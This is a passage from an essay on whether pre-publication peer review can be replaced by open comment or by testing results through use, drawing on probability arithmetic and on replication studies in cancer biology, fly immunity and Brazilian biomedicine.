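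Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for other groups gives:

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
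| 51% | 51.5% | 51.9% | 54.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

The gain from adding judges depends heavily on how accurate each one is. To argue that ordinary readers would do no worse than journal referees, Arvan and his co-authors cite studies in which referees barely agreed more often than chance, and note that this would put a referee's accuracy barely above 50%. But if ordinary readers are no more accurate than that, the majority verdict of 25 of them will be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. When most judges are wrong, as they may be about a polished paper with a hidden flaw, adding more makes the verdict worse.

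The other weak point is the assumption that readers judge independently. If 25 readers all follow the first commenter, the majority is right 60% of the time, less often than the majority of three independent referees. Arvan and his co-authors also prove a version of the theorem for scores. If each reader's score has variance σ², the average of *n* independent scores has variance σ²/*n*, so the average approaches the true value as *n* grows. But if readers' errors have a correlation of *r*, for example because they partly imitate each other, the variance is σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.2, 25 readers give about the same variance as four independent ones, and no number of readers can do better than five independent ones.

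Real readers share sources of error. In *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that they reasonably judge a paper partly by who wrote it, where it appeared and what others have said about it. Arvan and his co-authors respond by citing experiments in which scientists predicted which published findings would survive replication, both privately in a survey and by trading in markets where they could see what others thought. The markets did at least as well as the surveys. That is encouraging, but traders make money by correcting a mistaken price, while commenters may gain nothing by contradicting a popular view.

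Most papers might not attract 25 reviewers, but Arvan and his co-authors don't need that many. Their realistic comparison is between five reviews and three. They point out that when a journal rejects a paper, its referees' reports usually disappear, whereas an open archive would keep them all. Even so, a paper would need three reports from each of eight journals to reach 24. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time, going from three reviews to five makes the majority verdict only 3.5 percentage points more likely to be right.

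People also read unevenly, which the average doesn't show. If 100 papers received 500 reviews and the ten most popular took 32 each, the other 90 would get two apiece. An LSE article on barriers to post-publication review (2017) described uptake as relatively low, partly because researchers assume that a published paper has already passed review. Heesen and Bright suggest that editors could seek out reviewers for new papers, which would guarantee each paper a few readers but bring back much of the work that ending review before publication was meant to save.

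Open comment seems to work better as a search for mistakes than as a vote. If each of 25 independent readers has a one-in-three chance of noticing a fatal flaw, a majority will notice it only about 4% of the time, but at least one reader almost certainly will. That reader's comment then has to be read and understood by others, which sometimes happens. In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, posted a "theory of everything", and physicists discussed it on blogs and in further preprints until they agreed that it was flawed. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians publicly debated possible flaws in the proof, but a journal still accepted the papers in 2020.

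### Mastroianni and Elton

The best-known popular attack on peer review is *The rise and fall of peer review* (2022), published in Experimental History by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni. He treats universal refereeing as a failed experiment on science. It takes scientists an estimated 15,000 years of work every year, yet research productivity has been flat or falling for decades. Mastroianni admits that too much else changed after the Second World War for this trend to prove anything.

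Scientists' behaviour is better evidence for ending review before publication. Many send a rejected paper straight to another journal without acting on the reports, and almost nobody asks to see the reports on a published paper. They also read preprints without waiting for a referee's approval. This behaviour is rational if one committee's verdict depends partly on luck and specialists can judge work in their own field. It doesn't show that a journalist or a doctor could do without the verdict.

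Mastroianni distinguishes weak-link problems, where success depends on the quality of the worst work, from strong-link problems, where it depends on the best. Food safety is a weak-link problem, since one bad batch can poison people. He thinks science is a strong-link problem because false ideas eventually lose by being less useful, so filtering out bad papers matters less than letting good ones appear. This fits the long history of physics fairly well but fits medicine less well, since a patient may depend on the one paper about her drug, which could be among the worst.

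Elton, who defends peer review, fears that scientists will waste years on exciting mistakes. In 2023 a team claimed in preprints that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Experts pointed out errors and physically implausible claims from the first day, yet laboratories around the world dropped other work to test it. Elton thinks the laboratories could have saved those resources by listening to the experts, though people who want open comment could answer that the experts gave their verdict quickly and in public.

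Elton also counts about 500 papers on polywater, a supposed new form of water, and 3,200 on cold fusion. But most date from after refereeing became normal, so they are poor evidence that refereeing prevents such episodes.

Mastroianni and Elton disagree less than they seem to, and both want experiments. In a follow-up on Experimental History, *The dance of the naked emperors*, Mastroianni explains that he objects to a single system that everyone must use, and advises people who find peer review helpful to keep it. Elton calls the present system unacceptable but would rather strengthen it than end it, for instance with more statistical referees and enforced checklists.

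Mastroianni's follow-up also bears on Rowbottom's worry about a flood of papers. He says that if everyone could print a Nobel Prize certificate at home, nobody would bother, because it would be worthless. In the same way, he argues, scientists would stop producing weak papers if publication alone earned no credit. That is plausible if universities stop counting papers. Until they do, ending review would leave authors with the same reason to write papers and fewer obstacles to publishing them.

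### What counts of errors leave out

Much of this dispute concerns the mistakes that referees catch, but peer review may serve other purposes. Habgood-Coote, reviewing Levy's book, complains that would-be revolutionaries tend to judge the publishing system by one function, when it has to balance the interests of writers, readers, editors and the public.

One such function is to make authors careful before anyone reads the paper. Planted-error experiments cannot measure this, because they do not count mistakes that authors removed in case a referee noticed. Elton quotes a researcher who describes writing a paper as a balancing act between sounding interesting enough for the editor and avoiding claims that referees will reject. Even a poor referee could have this effect. If an author thinks there is an even chance that someone will spot a mistake, and that fixing it then would take three months,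 leaving it in means an average delay of six weeks, so it is worth spending an afternoon checking.

Review gives little protection against fraud, since invented data can look just like real data and the chance of discovery is tiny. Heesen and Bright fairly call it a "paper tiger" in this respect. An editor can be a stronger deterrent by asking for evidence. Mastroianni mentions one who began requesting raw data from authors after they had submitted their papers, and half of them withdrew. He offers this as a sign of how bad the literature is, but it also shows that an editor who can refuse publication can keep doubtful papers out of at least that journal.

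Mastroianni says he is more careful when no journal will vouch for him, because he then has only his reputation and the quality of the work to rely on. That may be true of a writer with a following. An unknown author can't be sure anyone will read a posted paper, but a paper sent to referees will get at least a couple of expert readers.

Review before publication also forces authors to revise. Elton cites a 1994 study of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which papers improved on 34 of 35 measures between submission and publication, with some of the largest gains in the discussion of limitations and the reporting of uncertainty. Heesen and Bright expect authors to keep welcoming useful comments if this review is abolished. But authors could then also ignore a referee who asked them to weaken a conclusion, and they have little reason to do that unprompted. Hopewell and colleagues found in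 a survey that such requests are fairly common. Compulsion can also do harm. Mastroianni imagines a referee who will accept a finding about puppy videos only if it also holds for cat videos, which tempts the author to keep testing cat videos until one works.

The third function is to guide people who cannot judge a paper themselves. Levy separates a paper's own data and arguments from what he calls higher-order evidence, which is evidence that the paper contains good evidence, such as acceptance by a selective journal. A journal's accepted papers can be better on average than the ones it receives, even though many rejected papers may be just as good.

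Levy tests the idea on a case that critics often use. Jason Stanley's 2005 book on knowledge grew out of a paper that three of the four leading philosophy journals had rejected, yet it became one of the most cited works in those journals. Levy has not read the book but is confident that it is excellent, because of its publisher, its author and the discussion it provoked. The referees had no evidence of its reception. Levy's argument explains how outsiders can reasonably rely on a journal's approval, but it also exposes a weakness in long-run credit. If readers think better of a work because others cite it, some of its later citations result from earlier ones rather than from fresh judgements of its quality. Levy leaves open whether another system should replace peer review.

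The signal that a paper has passed review can also mislead. Mastroianni compares peer review to a food inspector who only sniffs the beef, and argues that the "inspected" sticker is worse than none because people trust it too much. A leading journal took twelve years to retract a refereed paper linking vaccines to autism. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* adds that journal reviewers rarely prioritize checking accuracy, and that authors usually do not have to report enough for anyone to check it.

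Whether the "peer-reviewed" label does harm depends on how much people read into it. Someone who takes acceptance to raise the chance that a paper is sound from 50% to 67% is better off with the label, while someone who takes it as proof may be worse off. That is a reason to try explaining the label better before removing it. Under Heesen and Bright's scheme, a journal's approval would come later and rest on more opinions, which should make it more trustworthy. But journalists often report a finding in the week it appears, when only its authors would have vouched for it.

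### Fields that already publish first

Heesen and Bright point out that parts of mathematics and physics already work much as they propose. Researchers there treat a paper as published once it is on arXiv, and the journal version is almost an afterthought. These fields still function, which is evidence against the view that science needs referees to approve each paper before it appears.

Fields where researchers post preprints, such as physics, are weaker evidence for what would happen without pre-publication review, because most authors still send their papers to a journal. Mastroianni, who argues for ending review, acknowledges that people who post papers online still write them to get past referees. Any care that authors take because they expect a referee would remain in physics today but might disappear if review ended. These fields also don't show that open comment can do a referee's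 job. Arvan and his co-authors found no formal studies of how widely people discuss papers on arXiv, and Elton notes that the archive has declined to add comment threads because controversial ones would need constant moderation.

The fields also differ from others in how easily readers can check a paper and in who may act on it. A mathematician can check a proof from the paper alone, as Howard Robertson did with Einstein's, but a biologist usually can't check an experiment that way. Few members of the public act on a new theorem, whereas patients and doctors may act on a new drug trial.

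Aczel and colleagues agreed that a fair assessment of peer review would need more rigorous data. Arvan and his co-authors suggest gathering some through an archive, which would pick new manuscripts at random in one field and invite experts and other readers to rate them over six months or more. It would then follow the papers for one to three years to see how often others cited them and whether later work criticised them. Citations would mainly measure attention, so the organisers would also need to replicate a sample of the findings.

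## How building on a result tests it

Scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments just to check them. More often they assume a result is true and build on it. For example, a biologist might breed flies that lack a gene another laboratory has described, or a company might look for a drug that blocks that gene. If the result is false, the new work will often go wrong, and the researchers may find out why. Mastroianni relies on this check when he says that false ideas eventually lose because they are less useful.

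### What users have at stake

Suppose a second team decides to use the paper's new method for training neural networks in its next large model. The referees spent a few hours on the manuscript and lose little if they misjudged it. The second team will put in months of work and spend a great deal of money on computing, and it may have nothing to show for either if the method fails. It therefore has a strong reason to try the method on a small network first and to give it up quickly if the results are poor, and it can do both without an editor's agreement.

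The team also runs the method, which few referees do, so it can find faults that don't show in the text, such as a bug in the program. Other teams then try the method on larger networks, other data and different machines, which may expose weaknesses that never appeared in the authors' own runs. Unlike review, this testing continues for as long as people use the method.

On this view, two or three referees' opinions of a paper are a mild test, and a result that hundreds of people have relied on has passed a much harder one. The less likely those people would have been to succeed if the result were false, the harder the test.

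### What one success is worth

Let *s* be the chance that a follow-up succeeds if the original result is true, and *f* the chance that it succeeds if the result is false. Even with a true result, *s* is below 1, because good projects fail for ordinary reasons. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

odds of truth after a success = odds before × *s*/*f*

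odds of truth after a failure = odds before × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*)

Suppose half of 200 results are true, with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. Follow-ups succeed for 80 of the 100 true results and 10 of the 100 false ones, so true results account for 80 of the 90 successes and 20 of the 110 failures. One follow-up therefore raises the probability that a result is true from 50% to 89% if it succeeds, and lowers it to 18% if it fails.

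Now let *f* be 0.7, because the follow-up would probably have worked even if the result were false. True results still produce 80 successes, but false ones now produce 70, so a success raises the chance that the result is true only from 50% to 53%. The table adds a third case, a follow-up that needs the result to be true but is very hard to carry out.

| Kind of follow-up | *s* | *f* | Chance of truth after a success | After a failure |
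|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the result | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| Would probably work anyway | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | 40% |
| Needs the result, but very hard | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% |

It would take about 16 successes in undemanding projects to provide as much evidence as one success in a project that needed the result. If the hard project succeeds, the result is probably true, but if it fails, we learn almost nothing, because it would probably have failed even if the result were true.

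The same arithmetic applies to referees. Acceptance by the invented referees, who accept 60% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, doubles the odds that a paper is sound, while a success with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 multiplies them by eight. Three independent committees of that quality would all have to accept the paper to provide as much evidence. Nobody has measured *s* and *f* for typical research, though, so the comparison shows only that use could be the harsher test, not that it usually is.

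Two such successes would multiply the odds by 64, taking an even chance to more than 98%, but only if the follow-ups would go wrong for different reasons. Biologists who study how flies fight infection once thought that LPS, a molecule from the outer coat of some bacteria, triggered one of the fly's main defences. The early experiments used a commercial preparation of LPS. Researchers who later tested highly purified bacterial components found that the trigger was a different molecule, peptidoglycan. Any number of laboratories could have confirmed the first finding by using the same commercial preparation, so the variety of settings matters at least as much as the number of users.

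### When a use counts as a test

A use is *dependent* if it would probably fail were the result false, that is, if *f* is low. Suppose a laboratory reports that a certain protein helps flies survive fungal infection. A second laboratory makes dependent use of this result if it breeds flies without the protein, infects them with fungus and expects them to die sooner. If a third laboratory mentions the protein in its introduction and then measures something else, its success has no bearing on the claim.

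One paper can contain claims of both sorts. Teams that train networks with the new method depend on the claim that it works, but not on the explanation about noise. To test the explanation, someone would have to use it, for example by designing another way to reduce the noise and checking whether that also saved training steps.

The user must also be able to notice a failure. Suppose follow-ups succeed 80% of the time when the result is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If users mistake half of the failures for successes, they report success 90% of the time when the result is true and 55% of the time when it is false. A reported success then raises the probability that the result is true from 50% to only 62%, instead of the 89% it would reach if users noticed every failure. Users can easily overlook a failure when they have nothing to compare their outcome with, like the team that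 never runs the old training method. Others may notice a failure but never publish it, so the rest of the field doesn't learn of it.

Finally, the user has to trace the failure to the result. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. It also tests the instruments, materials and other theories that the experimenter relied on, so a failure shows only that the hypothesis or something else the experiment relied on is wrong. If the second team's network performs badly, the cause could be the new method, the team's data, its machines or a mistake in its program.

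Duhem's problem, that a failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong, protects established theories more than new results. Suppose a follow-up works if the result is true and the team does its own part properly, and fails otherwise. The team has a 70% chance of doing its part properly. If the result is new and has an even chance of being true, a failure lowers that chance to 23%, and the chance that the team did its part properly falls to 54%. But if the follow-up rests on a theory that everyone is 99% sure of, a failure lowers that figure only to 97%, while the chance that the team did its part properly falls to 2%, so the team would be right to look for its own mistake first.

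Researchers can reduce the problem with a control, a second run in which they change only the part under suspicion. The team could train the same network on the same data and machines with the standard method. If that run succeeds, the team's confidence in its own part might rise from 70% to 95%, and a failure with the new method would then lower the chance that the method works from 50% to about 5%.

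### Constant and Polanyi on use

The historian of technology Edward Constant addressed this problem in his 1999 article "Reliable Knowledge and Unreliable Stuff" in *Technology and Culture*. Machines break down constantly, yet engineers do not lose faith in the theories they used to design them. Law and Singleton's reply in the same journal, "Performing Technology's Stories" (2000), describes Constant's explanation as a Bayesian account of how engineering knowledge spreads across time and place. The calculation above shows the basic idea. Engineers have used a well-established theory successfully so often that one broken pump is mostly evidence of a fault in the pump, not in the theory.

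Constant calls this process "recursive practice", a phrase the historian Thomas Misa singles out in a review for American Scientist (2001). Engineers use the same equations and procedures repeatedly in new designs, and each outcome affects how far they trust them the next time. Confidence builds slowly over many uses, and it takes more than a few failures to undo it. That makes sense for knowledge with a long record, but not for a result that one laboratory announced last year. A group that treats such a result as established theory will blame its own equipment for too long when experiments based on it fail.

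The sociologists Law and Singleton do not dispute the facts of Constant's account, and they agree with him that the notion of "working" is problematic. They object that stories like his present objects as either working or not, in more or less one way, when the same object can work in several. Singleton describes finding her two-year-old son sitting happily at the wheel of an old tractor in a farm shed, where it worked as a safe toy. When she was a girl, she had driven the same tractor at haymaking, pulling a trailer that people loaded with bales. Their larger point is that accounts of technology help to shape it, but the tractor also illustrates dependent use. A seized engine would have stopped the haymaking without spoiling the boy's game. A report that something works is therefore evidence only about the job people used it for.

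Pitt (2001), in *What Engineers Know*, goes further than Constant and argues that engineering knowledge is far more reliable than scientific knowledge. Pitt says that two engineers with similar training may disagree about the most efficient solution to a problem, but will not flatly contradict each other if they start from the same assumptions. That agreement alone would not show that their knowledge is reliable, since people with the same training can share a mistake.

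Scientists also build on one another's work without making any device. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) compares them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever one person fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Polanyi thinks they would achieve almost nothing if they divided the pieces and worked separately, and that a single director would slow them to the speed of one person. In the same way, scientists choose their own problems but adjust to each other's published results.

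Polanyi used the puzzle to argue against the central planning of science, but it also suggests how scientists find errors. If a helper forces a piece into the wrong place, the pieces around it will not fit, and whoever is working on that part will notice. But if nobody is extending the puzzle there, the misplaced piece can stay indefinitely.

Polanyi thought scientists still had to judge results before building on them. Referees had to keep out "cranks, frauds and bunglers" or journals would be swamped, and scientists also rejected published work they found implausible. For example, in 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh reported simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire seemed to give it energies of up to a hundred electron volts. If true, Polanyi says, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find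 no fault with the experiment, but they did not believe it and none thought it worth repeating, and Polanyi concludes that they missed nothing by ignoring it.

In this case no one tested the result by building on it, because scientists had already decided it was not worth using. That saved them time, and according to Polanyi they were right. But the same habit would leave a surprising true result untested, a risk he accepted in order to keep bad work out.

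Tests by use may also come late. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither Polanyi nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, forty years after Einstein published it. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Physicists had already tested relativity in other ways, but a reader who wanted practical proof of a new theory might have to wait decades.

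### Drug companies and academic biology

Drug companies are close to ideal users for testing published results. Academic biologists publish thousands of claims that a particular protein drives a disease, and a company that believes one may spend years and many millions of dollars developing a drug to block the protein. If the claim is false, the drug will almost certainly fail, so companies usually repeat the key experiments before committing to a drug.

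For *Believe It or Not* (2011), Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah, at the German company Bayer, asked colleagues about 67 projects, most of them on cancer, that had started from published claims. Bayer's own data fully matched the published data in only 20% to 25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, discrepancies greatly prolonged the work or led the company to stop it. Claims from prestigious journals did no better, and neither did claims that several independent groups had published.

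A year later Glenn Begley, who had led cancer research at the American company Amgen, and the surgeon Lee Ellis reported a still lower figure in *Raise Standards for Preclinical Cancer Research*. Over about ten years, Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six, or 11%. When an experiment did not work, they discussed the differences with the original authors, sometimes borrowed their materials, and in some cases repeated the experiment under the authors' direction.

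These numbers do not give the share of papers that were false. If Amgen's scientists could confirm 80% of true findings and would also confirm 10% of false ones, a success rate of 11% would mean that only about 2% of the findings were true. If they could confirm only 20% of true findings, because the techniques were difficult or unfamiliar, and never confirmed a false one, 57% of the findings would be true. Help from the original authors makes the second case less likely at Amgen but doesn't rule it out. Whether a finding was false or just hard to reproduce hardly mattered to the company, because it could not base a drug on an effect its own laboratories could not produce.

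Other scientists complained that they could not check any of this. Begley and Ellis did not name the 53 papers. Some of the original authors had required Amgen to sign confidentiality agreements before they would share materials. Bayer did not identify its 67 projects either. Nobody outside the companies could therefore see the data behind the two most quoted pieces of evidence that published biology is unreliable. In 2016 Amgen published details of three failed attempts to confirm other work, on diabetes, obesity and neurodegeneration, but said it had no plans to release details of the 47 cancer papers it had failed to confirm.

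The organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology worked more openly, publishing their plans before they began and their data when they finished. They intended to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, but by 2021 they had completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because the papers left out necessary details and some authors would not help. The effects they found were typically 85% smaller than the original ones. Like the Amgen study, the project concentrated on prominent papers about cancer, where competition is intense, so results from less crowded fields might replicate better.

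### Fifty years of research on fly immunity

The immunologist Bruno Lemaitre, of the Swiss university EPFL, tried to find out what had happened to nearly all the major claims about how fruit flies resist infection. He had kept a mental list of doubtful papers for years. According to EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, the project, called ReproSci, took more than six years, and the researcher Hannah Westlake did much of the painstaking work.

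Westlake and Lemaitre extracted 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011. The cut-off gave other scientists at least a decade to build on each claim. Westlake searched other papers for evidence, and Lemaitre reviewed her verdicts. They counted a claim as "verified" if other work supported it and as "challenged" if other work contradicted it. In 2023 they put all the verdicts on a public website and invited the field to correct them. Several laboratories also tested 45 of the major claims experimentally, choosing ones that no published work had followed up.

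Lemaitre and colleagues (2025), in *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, report the overall results:

| Verdict | Claims before the experiments | Claims after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 603 | 610 | 61% |
| Partly verified | 75 | 75 | 7% |
| Mixed evidence | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| Challenged | 31 | 69 | 7% |
| Never independently tested | 285 | 240 | 24% |

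More than nine in ten of the verified claims had support from a laboratory other than the original one. That is a much better record than the drug companies reported, and it suggests that researchers in this field could usually build on what they read. Lemaitre's team attributes this record to the fly, which is easy to alter genetically, and to a habit of sharing materials quickly.

In the experiments, however, 38 of the 45 untested claims failed and seven held up. The team had picked 31 of the claims because they looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. It had picked the other 14 because they were easy to test, and seven of those failed. Only the 14 offer any guide to the remaining untested claims, and with so few, a failure rate of one-half is compatible with a true rate from about a quarter to three-quarters.

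Before these experiments, the published literature had openly contradicted only 31 of the 1,006 claims. Forty-five experiments then contradicted 38 more. Ordinary use had confirmed many true claims but publicly exposed fewer than half of the false ones now known.

Two of the cases show the difference between a claim that people build on and one they leave alone. The first concerns flies, which have two main alarm systems against microbes, the Toll and Imd pathways. In 2004 biologists placed a sensor protein called PGRP-SD in the Toll pathway, which responds to fungi and to one large group of bacteria. Other laboratories, working on related questions, then found that the protein attaches to material typical of the other large group of bacteria and that the Imd pathway controls its gene. These findings did not fit the 2004 claim, and in 2016 researchers using newly made mutant flies showed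 that PGRP-SD belongs to the Imd pathway.

In the second case, referees passed a 2006 paper that named five proteins, all found by the same method, as helping to switch on the Toll pathway. Later studies confirmed the importance of two of them. Nobody published a follow-up on the other three until ReproSci bred flies without them and found that the pathway could still switch on. The original experiments used an early gene-silencing technique that sometimes silenced the wrong genes as well. The 2006 paper was one of Lemaitre's own, and a reviewer of the companion paper on the experiments, Westlake and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity*, credits the team for re-examining it.

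### What the eLife reviewers objected to

The journal *eLife* publishes referees' reports alongside its papers, so readers can see the objections to the study by Lemaitre and colleagues. The main one concerns the word "verified", because the team relied mostly on published studies to decide whether other published studies were right. One referee points out that about 84% of the claims with a published follow-up were verified, against 16% of those the team tested in its own experiments. The gap may exist because the team chose suspicious claims for its experiments. But scientists may also tend to find what earlier papers lead them to expect, or to publish confirmations more readily than contradictions.

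Lemaitre replied that most verified claims are solid, since many of the older ones are now common knowledge that laboratories routinely rely on, and added confirmation bias to the discussion of limits. The website had also led to few corrections, with comments from other scientists changing the status of only three claims. Routine use is the stronger point, because a laboratory that uses an effect every week would have constant trouble if the claim were false. A claim supported by only one paper hasn't been tested this way, and the 61% includes both kinds.

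The referees also objected that the team had not registered its analysis in advance and had grouped untested claims with verified ones when looking for features that predict failure. That grouping can make obscure journals look better than they are, because fewer people check what they print. In the least prominent journals, 29% of claims had never been independently tested, compared with 18% in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*.

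EPFL's announcement called it surprising that failures were most common in highly prestigious journals. Before adjustment, the rate was 13% of claims in those three journals and 6% in the least prominent ones, but the 13% was only eight claims out of 62, and the difference was not statistically clear once the team allowed for other factors. The link with university rank was more robust. Claims from the 50 top-ranked universities were challenged 16% of the time, against 4% for unranked institutions, and most of that gap remained in nearly every version of the analysis. Some of it could still be due to the greater attention those claims receive, but approval by a famous journal or affiliation with a famous university clearly did not guarantee a sound claim.

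A referee of the paper by Westlake and colleagues criticized many of the experiments for using small samples and no statistical analysis. This is risky when nearly all the conclusions are negative, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Most of the experiments also tested a claim by a different method from the original, so the referee would call them "validation" rather than replication. Lemaitre's team likewise says it tested whether a claim holds generally, not whether the original procedure would give the original data again.

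Duhem's problem also applies when a new method disagrees with an old one. Either could be at fault, or the two could be measuring different things. For example, Westlake and her colleagues reported that a protein called SR-CI is unlikely to be important for engulfing bacteria, and presented this as contradicting a 2001 paper. The referee pointed out that the 2001 paper had said cells need the protein for optimal binding to bacteria, not that they need it for engulfing, and the new experiment did not test binding.

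The verdicts also come from insiders. Westlake and Lemaitre made most of the judgements, and Lemaitre co-authored 44 of the 400 papers. Insiders know which results their colleagues trust, and an outsider would probably have made worse choices about what to test. But old quarrels can affect insiders' judgements. Letting the whole field comment was a sensible remedy, though many laboratory heads were not interested in revisiting old cases.

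### What silence means

Many of the suspicious claims had a poor reputation before ReproSci examined them. Scientists had told one another informally that they could not reproduce the results, but they did not write this up, and the claims dropped out of use. Lemaitre told EPFL that this is the most effective way a field corrects such claims, and that findings that cannot be replicated are typically forgotten within 10 to 15 years.

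Up to a point, this is how testing by use is supposed to work. People tried to build on a result, failed and stopped. Someone who knows the field can treat a long lack of follow-up to an exciting paper as a bad sign. The same lack of follow-up means much less after a modest paper, since perhaps nobody had anything to add. But a new student, or a company searching for a drug target, may not have heard about the failures and will find only the original paper. Lemaitre wanted the website partly to keep young scientists from wasting time on such results.

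The team tried to estimate how many claims would fail if someone tested them all. Of the 240 still untested, 111 fit current knowledge of fly immunity, 22 conflict with it, and 107 could go either way. Counting the first group as true, the second as false and half of the third as false gives about 145 failures out of 1,006, or 14%. EPFL puts the figure between 15% and 18%. If between a quarter and three quarters of the third group were false, the total would be roughly 12% to 17%. None of these estimates allows for errors among the 610 verified claims, or for claims that fit current knowledge only because that knowledge is wrong.

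### Repeating ordinary experiments

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative chose ordinary claims, whereas ReproSci and the drug companies gave special attention to claims that somebody found important or doubtful. In *Estimating the Replicability of Brazilian Biomedical Science*, Amaral and colleagues (2025) selected experiments from papers by Brazilian laboratories. The experiments used one of three common techniques: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze test of rodent anxiety. A network of more than 50 laboratories repeated them, and the organisers tried to have several laboratories repeat each one.

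The researchers ended with 97 valid replications of 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria they used. One criterion, for example, was whether the new result was statistically significant in the same direction, and another was whether the original result fell within the range that the new data would predict. Most replication rates reported as a single percentage depend on a similar choice. The original effects were on average about 60% larger than the new ones.

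The organisers also had to discard many attempts because the laboratories departed too far from the plan or ran into technical trouble. The teams were willing and had a written protocol, yet they often failed to carry it out. So *s* may be well below 0.8 even for competent scientists, which matters when interpreting a failure to build on a paper.

ReproSci's 61% and the much worse Brazilian figures measure different things. ReproSci counted a claim about fly immunity as verified if later work supported its conclusion by any route, so a poor experiment with a correct conclusion would pass. The Brazilian teams repeated particular experiments, which failed if the measured effect did not appear again, even if the conclusion was correct. Scientists who build on a paper often need only its conclusion, and in that respect ReproSci's measure is closer to what use tests.

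It is still uncertain how many of ReproSci's verified claims would hold up in an experiment designed to refute them. One of the *eLife* referees suggested finding out by drawing a random sample of all the claims, including those that the literature supports, and testing them with new experiments.

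## How false results survive being built on

Later papers that support a claim, like those ReproSci relied on, test it fairly only if their results would have been different had the claim been false. A false claim can have hundreds of supporting papers if researchers cite it when their own results don't depend on it, don't publish their failures, repeat the flaw that produced it, or analyse their data so freely that almost any study seems to succeed.

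### Citing a claim without needing it

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. Many specialists came to believe that patients' muscle fibres make β amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. To see what this belief was based on, Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected 242 papers that discussed it and mapped the 675 citations in their statements about it.

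Only ten of the papers contained measurements that could show whether the protein or the molecules it comes from were unusually common in patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, though a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94% of the citations to the ten papers went to the four supportive ones. The laboratory that published those four had also published conflicting results, and it never again cited one of the papers that reported them.

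Most of the other papers added no evidence about patients. Of the citation chains that led back to the data, 95% passed through four review articles by a single research group. Later authors also cited guesses as facts. One paper suggested that the protein may build up early in the disease, and later authors cited it as having shown this.

Seventeen papers look more like they depended on the claim, because in them researchers made cells or animals overproduce the protein or its precursor to imitate the disease. But too much of a protein may harm muscle whether or not patients' muscles ever make it, so these experiments could succeed even if the claim was false.

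Greenberg did not prove the claim false, and calculated that even-handed citation would have left opinion about evenly divided. But the belief guided treatment trials, and researchers used it to justify grant applications. The same pattern appears in research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that 51 follow-up studies cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned whether the operation works received two citations.

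### Failures that nobody publishes

In the earlier example, follow-ups succeed 80% of the time if a result is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so one success raised the probability that the result is true from 50% to 89%. Now suppose ten teams try independently and only those that succeed publish.

Suppose ten teams independently try to build on a result that is as likely to be true as false, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the result is true, at least one team is almost certain to succeed. If it is false, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Someone who hears only that a team has succeeded should therefore put the chance that the result is true at 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 61%. If all ten teams had reported and only one had succeeded, the result would almost certainly be false, because exactly one success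 in ten happens 39% of the time when the result is false and about four times in a million when it is true.

Usually nobody can count the negative results that go unpublished. Drug trials are an exception, because companies register them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2008 analysis of 74 registered trials of antidepressants. Of the 38 trials with positive results, 37 appeared in journals as positive. Of the 24 with negative results, three appeared as negative, five appeared with their results recast as positive, and 16 did not appear. Among these 62 trials, a doctor who read the journals would have found 42 reported as positive and three as negative.

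The journals made antidepressants look more reliably effective than the trials did. This does not mean that the drugs fail, since chance alone would not produce 38 positive trials out of 74.

### Studies that share a flaw

Biologists do many of their experiments on cell lines, populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The best known is HeLa, which researchers grew in 1951 from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. HeLa cells multiply so fast that a few strays can take over another dish. If nobody notices, the laboratory sends the cells to colleagues under the old label. Several teams may then publish matching results on what they believe are intestinal cells because they are all studying the same cervical cancer.

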